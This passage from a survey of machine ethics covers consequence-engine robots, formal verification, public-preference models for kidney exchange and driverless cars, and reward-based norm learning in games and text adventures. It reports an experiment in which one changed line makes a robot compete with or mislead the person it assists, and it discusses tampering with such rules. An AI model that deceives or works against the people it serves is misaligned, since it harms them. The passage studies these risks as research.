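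*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a simulator called a consequence engine, which models the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. The robot simulates each possible action and separately scores the danger to itself and to the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the paper's example, a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions.

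| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot and the human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is better than a fall. Winfield and colleagues compare this to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm.

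The test used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Other e-pucks, which could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, stood in for humans. Every half second, the rescuer's software simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. Instead of the hand-written scores in the table, the real system used a calculation that pulled the robot towards its goal and, when the simulation predicted danger to another robot, more strongly towards that robot.

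On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When a second robot, acting as the "human", headed for the hole, the first robot left its route and got in the way, so the second robot's obstacle avoidance turned it aside. The first robot then carried on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report success in all cases, but they don't say how many runs there were.

The robot did much worse with two "humans" who started at equal distances from the hole. It saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. It saved neither in roughly 14 runs. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes one of these failures as "really great dithering".

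The robot dithered because its simulation predicted the same danger to both, so neither rescue scored better. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe, it tried to save both until it was too late to save either. Its controller also kept no memory of its earlier actions, so a rescue it had begun had no advantage half a second later. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to one of the two first. The rescuer went to that one and occasionally had time to save the other.

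Cave et al.'s unranked pairs of actions needed a tie-breaking rule that moral theory doesn't supply. Winfield's robot also needed one, because its options were comparable but equally good. A person might not know whom to save either, but would probably see that going to one of them is better than hesitating. A designer could have the robot choose at random and stick to its choice. A physical trial revealed a gap that nobody would notice in the table of four actions, which supports Gips's hope that programming a theory would expose what it leaves out.

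The robot also had a good deal of help in the successful rescues. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the simulation ran on a separate laptop. The programmers had entered a description of the arena in advance, so the robot couldn't respond to changes in its environment. The "human" travelled in a straight line unless something blocked it, whereas a confused patient near a staircase would be much harder to predict. Winfield claims that even minimally ethical robots could be useful, but he and his colleagues don't claim that this robot is ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept.

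### The same robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed that it takes little to make such a robot act against the person it helps. They used two Nao robots, one standing in for a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant robot knew which was correct and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one.

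About once a second the assistant worked out which button the "human" was heading for and predicted where both of them would end up after each of its five options. It then scored each outcome by distance from the wrong button. If d is the final distance in metres, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This comes to about 0.08 for someone standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for someone a metre away from it. The programmers then wrote one line to say whose score counted:

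- The helpful robot used the human's score.
- The competitive robot used its own score.
- The aggressive robot used the human's score with a minus sign in front.

The helpful robot did nothing when the "human" was heading for the correct button, and pointed to the correct one when it wasn't. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the "human". The aggressive robot let the "human" make mistakes, and pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was about to succeed.

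Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone both require predicting what the person will do. The Andersons' method could be changed in the same way, because a robot that sorts its actions from best to worst could just as easily choose the worst.

Vanderelst and Winfield are more worried about the practical consequences. A dishonest manufacturer could hide exploitative behaviour in a product. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Engineers could encrypt the rules, or have each robot check them against a secure server. A robot that failed the check would run without explicit ethics. But determined attackers could steal the keys. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about embedding ethical decision-making in safety-critical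 robots at all.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. To avoid pedestrians, a driverless car has to predict where they will go, whether or not it has any moral rules, so leaving out the rules would not remove the ability that makes an attack dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that attackers would find an ordinary car much harder to turn into a weapon, because explicit ethics concentrates the car's behaviour in a few rules. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their experiment does show that good results in trials are evidence only about the exact program tested.

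### What a proof can cover

In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a robot's program has some property, rather than watch how the robot behaves in trials. In one common form, model checking, a computer works through every state that a model of the program can reach and checks whether any of them breaks the rule. A complete check will find any failure the model contains, including a rare one that thirty-three trial runs could miss.

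*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) outlines a system that Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues designed in 2016. A rational agent chooses between separate options, while other layers handle continuous movement. The agent has an ethical policy that ranks abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", by importance. Something outside the agent labels each option with the principles it would breach, and the agent picks the option that is least unethical according to the policy.

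Suppose a care robot can either break down a locked door or leave an injured patient on the other side without help. If its policy ranks preventing harm above protecting property, the robot should break the door. A proof can establish that the robot will follow this ranking for every combination of labels and options in the model. This can include cases where every option violates some duty, which is where people would most like a guarantee.

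The proof takes the labels as given. If the patient is lying against the door, breaking it could injure her, so the action should be labeled as harm as well as property damage. If the harm label is missing, the robot breaks the door and the proof remains valid, because the robot made the right choice given the labels.

According to Charisi and colleagues, such errors can enter when the system turns continuous sensor readings into the discrete statements it reasons with, such as "the patient has refused". There are many ways to make this conversion. Errors can also enter because programmers usually have to settle on one interpretation of terms like "harm", whose meaning depends on context. Charisi and colleagues conclude that these methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context, choose the ethical theory and verify the system before anyone uses it.

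A proof is also useful only if the designers choose the right property to prove. In the dithering runs, the robot may well have followed its rule at every step, since every move scored equally well under the rule. A proof that it always chose a least harmful action would then have held even as both "humans" fell in. The designers would have needed to check a different property, such as whether the robot always saves someone when it has time to. But verification could catch a minus sign like the one in the aggressive robot, if someone checked the version of the program that was running.

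### Who chose the features

In all these systems, people decided beforehand what mattered morally and how to measure it. Ethicists named GenEth's features and judged how far each was present in an action. Winfield's group rated falling into a hole 10 and a collision 4. Vanderelst and Winfield decided that the "human" wanted to reach the correct button. The machines combined these judgements, sometimes in ways their designers hadn't worked out in advance, but didn't add any new moral considerations.

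GenEth goes furthest towards dealing with this. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposed deriving the features and duties themselves from dialogue with ethicists. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them or use a wider range of scores. For example, an ethicist might enter two refusals with identical scores, but say that the robot should accept one patient's refusal and question the other's because she has dementia. The ethicist could then resolve the contradiction by adding the patient's competence as a feature. This only works while ethicists are supplying verdicts, which they no longer do once the robot is working on a ward.

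Hooker and Kim try to do without ethicists' verdicts. In their approach, someone may act for a reason only if she can rationally believe that the reason would still hold if everyone who had it acted on it. A shoplifter who steals a watch because she can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everybody did so. They argue that their approach protects autonomy better than scores do. If violating one manager's autonomy benefits 10,000 shareholders, they say, the Andersons would have to score the violation at −10,001 to prevent it. They assume that GenEth adds up the duties, which it doesn't. A clause can rule out a severe violation whatever the benefit, although the program would need a suitable case to learn it from.

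Hooker and Kim's test depends heavily on how someone describes an action. An ambulance driver's plan to use his siren whenever he is in a hurry fails, because the city would crack down if every driver did this. The plan passes if he describes it as using the siren only when traffic makes him late for his boss, because that rarely happens. Hooker and Kim block this by requiring the most general description that is true to the driver's reasoning. Somebody still has to decide which description that is, and a robot's programmer would have to do it for every rule.

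Recent work has made little progress on this problem. Dennis and colleagues list representing and scoring morally relevant factors among the open challenges. They mention Ramanayake and Nallur's set of eldercare dilemmas, organised by conflicting values, but researchers would still have to convert these into a form that a program can use. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* proposes guiding care robots with functions that score the agent, the deed and the consequences, and people again choose what the functions measure. Researchers who estimate weights from the public's choices usually select the features first. Language models that follow written rules can process a situation described in ordinary words, so they have less need for a fixed list of features, but it is harder to find out which features affected the decision.

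Companies are selling robots that have to make similar choices. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people that tracks its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. Its makers have to decide what counts as not feeling well, and whether a user who wants to be left alone can stop the message.

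## Learning people's moral preferences for a single kind of decision

The makers of ElliQ, a companion robot, could ask the public when it should message a caregiver, instead of deciding themselves or having ethicists score each option. Researchers have tried this mainly with decisions that recur in the same form, such as which patient should get a kidney. They describe cases, ask people to choose between them, fit a model to the answers, and have a program apply the model to new cases.

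### Breaking ties between kidney swaps

In a kidney exchange, a program looks for swaps between patients' donors, and several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two others have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others, so one of those two has to wait. Both choices allow the same number of transplants, so if the program only maximises that number, which patient gets a kidney depends on details of its code.

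*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's moral judgements to break such ties. Its participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

One hundred people each named four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers dropped attributes that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health problems that people can supposedly control, such as those from drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, and other health problems 44 and 9 times. Dependents came a distant fourth, with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the top three. They had given age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its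 count.

They then reduced each attribute to two values, which gave eight possible patients. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose who should get the kidney in each.

To turn these 8,092 choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every type of patient has a positive score s, and the model predicts that

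P(A chosen over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A's score is 3 and B's is 1, this comes to 3/4, so people would be expected to choose A three times out of four. Scores of 30 and 10 would give the same answer. Because only the ratios matter, the researchers could set the highest score to 1.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that best predict people's choices, though the predictions rarely match exactly. In an example from the paper, 63% of people prefer patient a to b, 72% prefer a to c, and 58% prefer b to c. The best scores for a, b and c are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 71% and 59%. The table shows the scores from the real survey.

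| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
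| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old who drinks heavily over the 70-year-old who hardly drinks, both otherwise healthy (0.103 / 0.173).

The matching program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Then, among all the matchings with that many transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It never gives up a transplant to favour a high-scoring patient, because nobody in the survey was asked to compare, say, two patients of one type with three of another.

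Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Both versions of the program found matches for about 62% of pairs. Without the scores, all eight types of patient found matches at about the same rate, but with them, the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Using the scores to break ties could therefore greatly reduce the chance of a transplant for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood.

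In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) objected to using the scores as weights. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the scores with evenly spaced values in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The simulated outcomes hardly changed, so they concluded that the outcomes depend almost entirely on how the patients are ranked.

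That reply holds for overall rates but not for every decision. Suppose the program must break a tie by saving either one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, or two patients of the second type. The first option wins by 1.003 to 0.472 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the equal steps, so the choice of numbers determines which patients are saved.

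### Models that vote

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) applies a method that allows for differences between people to their survey data. Another approach models each person separately and then combines the models through something like an election.

Noothigattu and colleagues did this for driverless cars, with data from the Moral Machine. This website showed visitors accidents that a car with failed brakes could not avoid, and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. According to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), a typical session had 13 scenarios, with twenty kinds of character who differed in gender, age, social status, fitness and species. The site's creators wanted to learn how people make such decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues realised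 that they could also use the answers to automate the decisions. Their system has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people.
2. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences.
3. It merges the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the summary model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

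The models in the second step resemble Bradley-Terry but use a different curve. Each outcome has a typical value for the voter, calculated from its features, and the value she acts on varies randomly around it. The probability that she chooses one outcome over another depends on the gap between their typical values. With a gap of about 0.67, she has a 75% chance of choosing the outcome with the higher typical value.

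Different voting rules can normally pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose 40 people rank three outcomes in the order A-B-C, 35 in the order C-B-A, and 25 in the order B-C-A. If only first places count, A wins with 40 votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins with 125 points, C gets 95, and A comes last with 80. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this can't happen with their summary model, because the outcome with the highest typical value wins or ties for first place under every common voting rule.

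This spares designers from choosing between voting rules, but only because the summary model removes the kind of division that makes the rules disagree. The proof works because, in the summary model, a ranking that places the better of two outcomes higher is always at least as common as the same ranking with those two outcomes swapped. Real populations can contain opposed blocs, like the 100 people above, and no summary model of this kind could reproduce their votes.

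There is also little information about each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest collecting a few dozen comparisons per person, but their data average 14. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* partly addresses this by treating each person as a variation on the norms of a group, so that a few answers reveal more about that person. But this may make someone with unusual views appear more typical than she is.

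In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to a service that transports donated food. The service has to trade equity against efficiency, because sending food to the people who need it most may mean a longer drive. The people affected by the service each build a computational model of their own views, and these models vote on their behalf. Participants can inspect the models that represent them, whereas Moral Machine visitors answered 13 questions and had no comparable control.

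According to a summary of *WeBuildAI* by the Institute for the Future of Work, participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. Participants' confidence is a weaker test of a model than its accuracy, since people can be wrong about how they decide. But their confidence matters for legitimacy, especially when they have to live with the results. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that community participation can align algorithms with local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible.

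### The same patients on another day

All these methods assume that a person's answers reveal something fairly stable. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency but doesn't explain it. A predicted 75% chance of choosing patient A could mean that three quarters of people always choose A, or that everyone chooses A three quarters of the time. Freedman and colleagues showed each pair to each person only once, so their data can't distinguish these cases.

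In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that recurred in every session with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which had usable data from 52 participants, people almost never changed their answers to the three easy recurring comparisons. On the three controversial ones, they gave their own most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six the same way every time.

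People are less consistent than those percentages suggest. If someone has an independent 86% chance of giving her usual answer each time she is asked the same question, any two of her answers have about a 24% chance of differing (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A survey that asks her once has a 14% chance of recording the answer she usually rejects.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. This is a problem for designers, because close cases also reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some surveys try to save time by choosing each new question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that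 the success of these surveys depends on assumptions about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. An invented respondent who always followed fixed rules reached only 89%, so fitting a model to 60 answers can by itself produce about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement, leaving roughly 9 for real inconsistency. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But when comparing different people, they fitted each person's model to all of that person's sessions, which reduces fitting errors and probably makes strangers look more alike than they would on one session's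 data.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients differed in eight features, including dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and they changed them more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

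The researchers then grouped people by how consistent their answers were and how much their fitted models changed. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both ways than for the 147 who were stable in both. A version of the language model GPT-2 that the researchers fine-tuned on pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual models for every group.

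These gaps are partly built into the comparison, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question both ways. In three of four tests, however, when a model was trained on one session and tested on later ones, its error rate for the least stable people rose with the number of questions since training. Random inconsistency alone would have kept the error rate roughly level. These people's way of deciding may have been drifting, although growing boredom could have the same effect.

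People who were more stable also came to rely more heavily, over the sessions, on whichever feature mattered most to them. They might have been tired, in which case a designer should probably trust the early answers, or they might have worked out what they cared about, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened and that researchers should ask people for their reasons. Methods exist for both cases, such as giving recent answers more weight or making a model less sensitive to noisy ones, but a designer has to know why the answers changed to choose between them.

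### When the survey leaves something out

A fitted model can only use the features in the survey. Freedman and colleagues' program can't distinguish a mother of three from someone with no children, because dependents came fourth in their first survey and were left out of the second. The answers to the second survey wouldn't reveal the omission. In GenEth, two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts showed the ethicist that a feature had to be added, but in a survey the same conflict looks like ordinary disagreement between respondents.

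Including the wrong features is just as serious. The Moral Machine showed people's social status, so visitors could base their choices on it whether or not a car should consider it. Letting participants propose the features and say which ones a policy should ignore, as Freedman and colleagues did, is a reasonable safeguard. Most of their participants rejected race. Leaving race out prevents a program from learning to use it directly, though the researchers admit that subtler bias could remain.

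People may also combine the right features in ways that a simple model can't represent. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, someone might care a great deal whether a patient has any children but not whether the patient has two or four. A model that adds the same amount for every child will misjudge this person's preferences, however many questions the person answers. Some interviewees ignored most features to make the decision easier, or gave patients a point for each advantage.

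This problem looks fixable. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds models from decision rules that people reported in these interviews. It finds that the models predict kidney choices accurately and give more insight into how people decide than standard methods do. But they only model how people use the listed features, so they won't reveal any that are missing from the list.

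### Quick answers and considered views

Freedman and colleagues' second survey took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per choice. Participants had no medical training, and no patient's life depended on their answers. They may have known little about how skin cancer in remission affects survival. They might have answered differently after hearing from a transplant surgeon or a patient on the waiting list.

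The interviews give some evidence of this. Four of the 20 people changed their opinions during the conversation. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. Such changes differ from the instability in the repeated surveys. A person could give the same quick answer in ten survey sessions and abandon it after five minutes of discussion, so a high stability score doesn't show that a view is well considered.

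Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and don't claim to have found such views. They say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff, and give whoever sets the priorities access to expert advice. Boerstler and colleagues think a simple survey with a single session may be enough when the answers are likely to be clear, or when 80% to 90% stability will do. But they think policies on matters as grave as kidney allocation should rest on studies that check whether people's answers change over time.

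That seems right, but it makes surveys slower and more expensive, and people drop out. Fewer than a third of Keswani and colleagues' participants gave usable answers in three sessions. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, so even the results of careful surveys may not apply to everyone else.

### What a majority can justify

Even if a survey asked about the right features and recorded everyone's considered views, the majority could still be wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises researchers who judge an algorithm's ethics by how closely it matches the Moral Machine answers, because this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Boerstler and colleagues add that aggregating answers can drown out minority opinions, citing *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023).

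Noothigattu and colleagues answer that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so designers have to use an approximation that society can accept. Their system would vote only if every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not settle what to do. They also quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may give better results than using any one person's, because individual moral mistakes cancel out.

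Mistakes cancel out only if people make different ones. If most respondents wrongly regard heavy drinking as a simple matter of choice, asking a million more people will only produce a more precise estimate of their error. The drinking scores in the kidney survey may well partly reflect such blame, and the data can't show whether it is fair.

A better defence is that somebody has to set the priorities anyway. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees often choose the weights in existing exchanges, in ways that are hard for outsiders to follow. A public survey at least shows where the weights come from, and a simulation can show which patients would lose out before anyone uses the weights. Doctors could also review the results. In the interviews, 13 of the 20 people thought AI might be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

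Instead of using a committee, an exchange could break ties by lottery, which would give a 70-year-old drinker the same chance in a tie as anyone else. The kidney survey asked people to pick one patient from every pair, so they couldn't say that they would rather toss a coin. That option would be easy to add, and without it, a designer would have trouble claiming that the public had chosen to rank patients at all.

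## Teaching norms through rewards in games and simulated worlds

A survey can record a single choice, such as which of two patients people would give a kidney to, but many norms apply to a series of actions. A robot might give each reminder politely and still wear a patient down over an afternoon. To teach such norms, researchers often let a system act in a game or small simulated world and reward it for behaving well.

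In a simulated world, a computer can record and score every action, and restart from the same situation thousands of times. This is useful because systems that learn from rewards usually begin by acting almost at random. A hospital would not let a robot learn by trial and error, with thousands of real patients, that it should not pester them.

The philosopher Julia Haas (2020), in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, describes a "translation problem": how to turn insights about human norms and values into a form that designers can implement in machines. She proposes using the principles of reinforcement learning to study how people think morally, then designing artificial systems based on the resulting theory. She illustrates this with a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, where an agent learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing, as behavioural economists have described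 them.

Haas admits that her argument depends on her being right about the human mind. If she is, designers could measure how much profit people will give up to be fair and aim for the same trade-off in a machine.

### A price or a limit

Designers can add a norm to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + w × moral reward

The moral reward is often a penalty, and the weight w sets how much it counts. Alternatively, designers can leave the task reward alone and limit the violations:

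maximise expected task reward, subject to expected violations ≤ d

Suppose the care robot that earns a point for each dose also loses w points whenever it presses someone who has refused. If pressing works half the time, it earns half a point on average before the penalty, so the robot will learn to press patients unless w is above 0.5. The weight needed depends on the size of the reward. If the hospital later makes each dose worth ten points, w must be above 5, and a weight of 1 no longer protects patients. If the weight is very high and the robot can't reliably tell a refusal from a mumble, it may learn to give up on anyone who doesn't answer clearly.

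A limit of two violations a day would hold however much reward the robot earned for a dose. But the robot would have no reason to avoid the two violations it was allowed, and would probably use them on the patients who give in most easily. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot could also commit no violations for six days and then pressure fourteen patients on the seventh. A limit of zero may rule out every option, for example when the robot must either pressure a patient or let her come to harm.

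### Rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

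The table shows how two moral rewards change this. One subtracts 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, and the other gives each player the sum of both players' points.

| Own move | Other player's move | Own points | With the penalty | Sum of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

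Any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, because defecting gains only one point. Against a defector, defecting is still better, by 1 to 0. Rewarding the sum of both players' scores makes cooperation better in both cases, by 6 to 4 against a cooperator and by 4 to 2 against a defector.

These rewards reflect different moral views. The penalty is deontological because it depends on whether an act follows a norm. The sum is utilitarian because only the total counts. A player who maximises the sum will keep cooperating with someone who exploits her every time, which many people would call foolish rather than good.

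In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used rewards like these to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. In each round the model received the table of points and both players' previous moves, and had to answer "action1" or "action2". The researchers never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt, so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had already learned about the game. They did tell it to score as many points as possible, even when the training rewarded something else.

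The model couldn't see its opponent's current move, so the 3-point penalty applied when it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. It trained for 1,000 episodes, either against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, or against another model that was also learning. Against tit-for-tat, the results depended on the reward:

- With its own points as the reward, the model learned to defect.
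- With only the penalty, it almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also came to cooperate more in general, although it lost nothing by defecting against a defector.
- With the sum as the reward, it learned to cooperate.
- With its own points and the penalty together, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators.

Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. These models only partly dropped the selfish strategy during the second phase, but the researchers report that they later played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

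### Moving to other games

The researchers then tested the models on four new games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions relabeled "action3" and "action4". The table gives the total points that both players receive in one round.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
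| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The model trained on the penalty almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. The model trained on the sum cooperated almost every time, even in Defective Coordination. Against a random opponent in that game, defecting would have produced an average sum of 4 points a round, while cooperating produced 1. The model had learned to cooperate, which maximised the sum in the game it trained on, rather than to maximise the sum in general.

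The penalty's success should also be interpreted with some caution. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, so neither choice is more cooperative than the other. The researchers arbitrarily labeled one choice "defection", and a model that never "defects" in this game has followed that label.

Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned labels and positions in the points table. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral ones did worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect. In a version without points, the model chose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Its choices were closer to random but still leaned the way it had been trained.

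*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the lesson generalised, and that Tennant and colleagues rewarded only the model's answers, not its reasoning. The objection about similarity seems right, and the swapped labels are strong evidence for it. The experiment also can't show whether rewards work better than instructions, because telling the untrained model to care about a moral value made it no better at giving a permitted answer.

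Models can also be trained on such games without rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. This method still requires someone to write the formula for the moral player's preferences. Even before any such training, larger models differ in how much they cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma with a moral setting, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B rarely cooperated with any opponent.

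### Theft and murder in text adventures

Text adventures allow far more actions than cooperating and defecting, including stealing and killing. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the moral content of 25 such games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of code, marking each place where something morally important could happen. They recorded whether an act was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was, from 1 to 3. They rated murder 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. They counted an act as immoral if any aspect of it was bad, even if the circumstances might justify it.

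The games' own scoring matched ordinary morality poorly. In walkthroughs written by experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. A player could earn points for killing a lizard gruesomely but got none for helping an old man.

The researchers' basic agent used the language model GPT-2 to suggest actions and learned which ones earned points. They added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained to judge short descriptions of acts. Whenever the second model rated an action as immoral, the program subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which effectively banned it. For comparison, they tried a penalty of 0.5 points after each immoral action. They also tested both methods with the students' labels in place of the second model's ratings. In the table, harm is the total seriousness of an agent's immoral acts towards others in one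 episode.

| Player | Harm | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, using the judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, using the judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, using the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, using the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

With the judge, the ban reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. About half of that reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and harm rose in three others. The students' labels worked much better, so the main weakness was the judge, which answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. The judge was also given only the action itself, so its input might have been a sentence such as "I take lamp" with no information about whose lamp it was. A penalty can reflect an action's consequences because it comes afterwards,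 though here it worked less well than a ban.

The agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so this experiment shows only that behaving well does little to lower the score of a player that makes little progress. The human experts did more harm in total because they finished the games, and finishing may require some harmful acts. But for each percentage point of progress, they did about a quarter as much harm as the agent with the judge and the ban. A more capable agent would meet more situations where winning and behaving well conflict, and a ban might then lower its score by many more points.

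### Ranking norms on the trolley tracks

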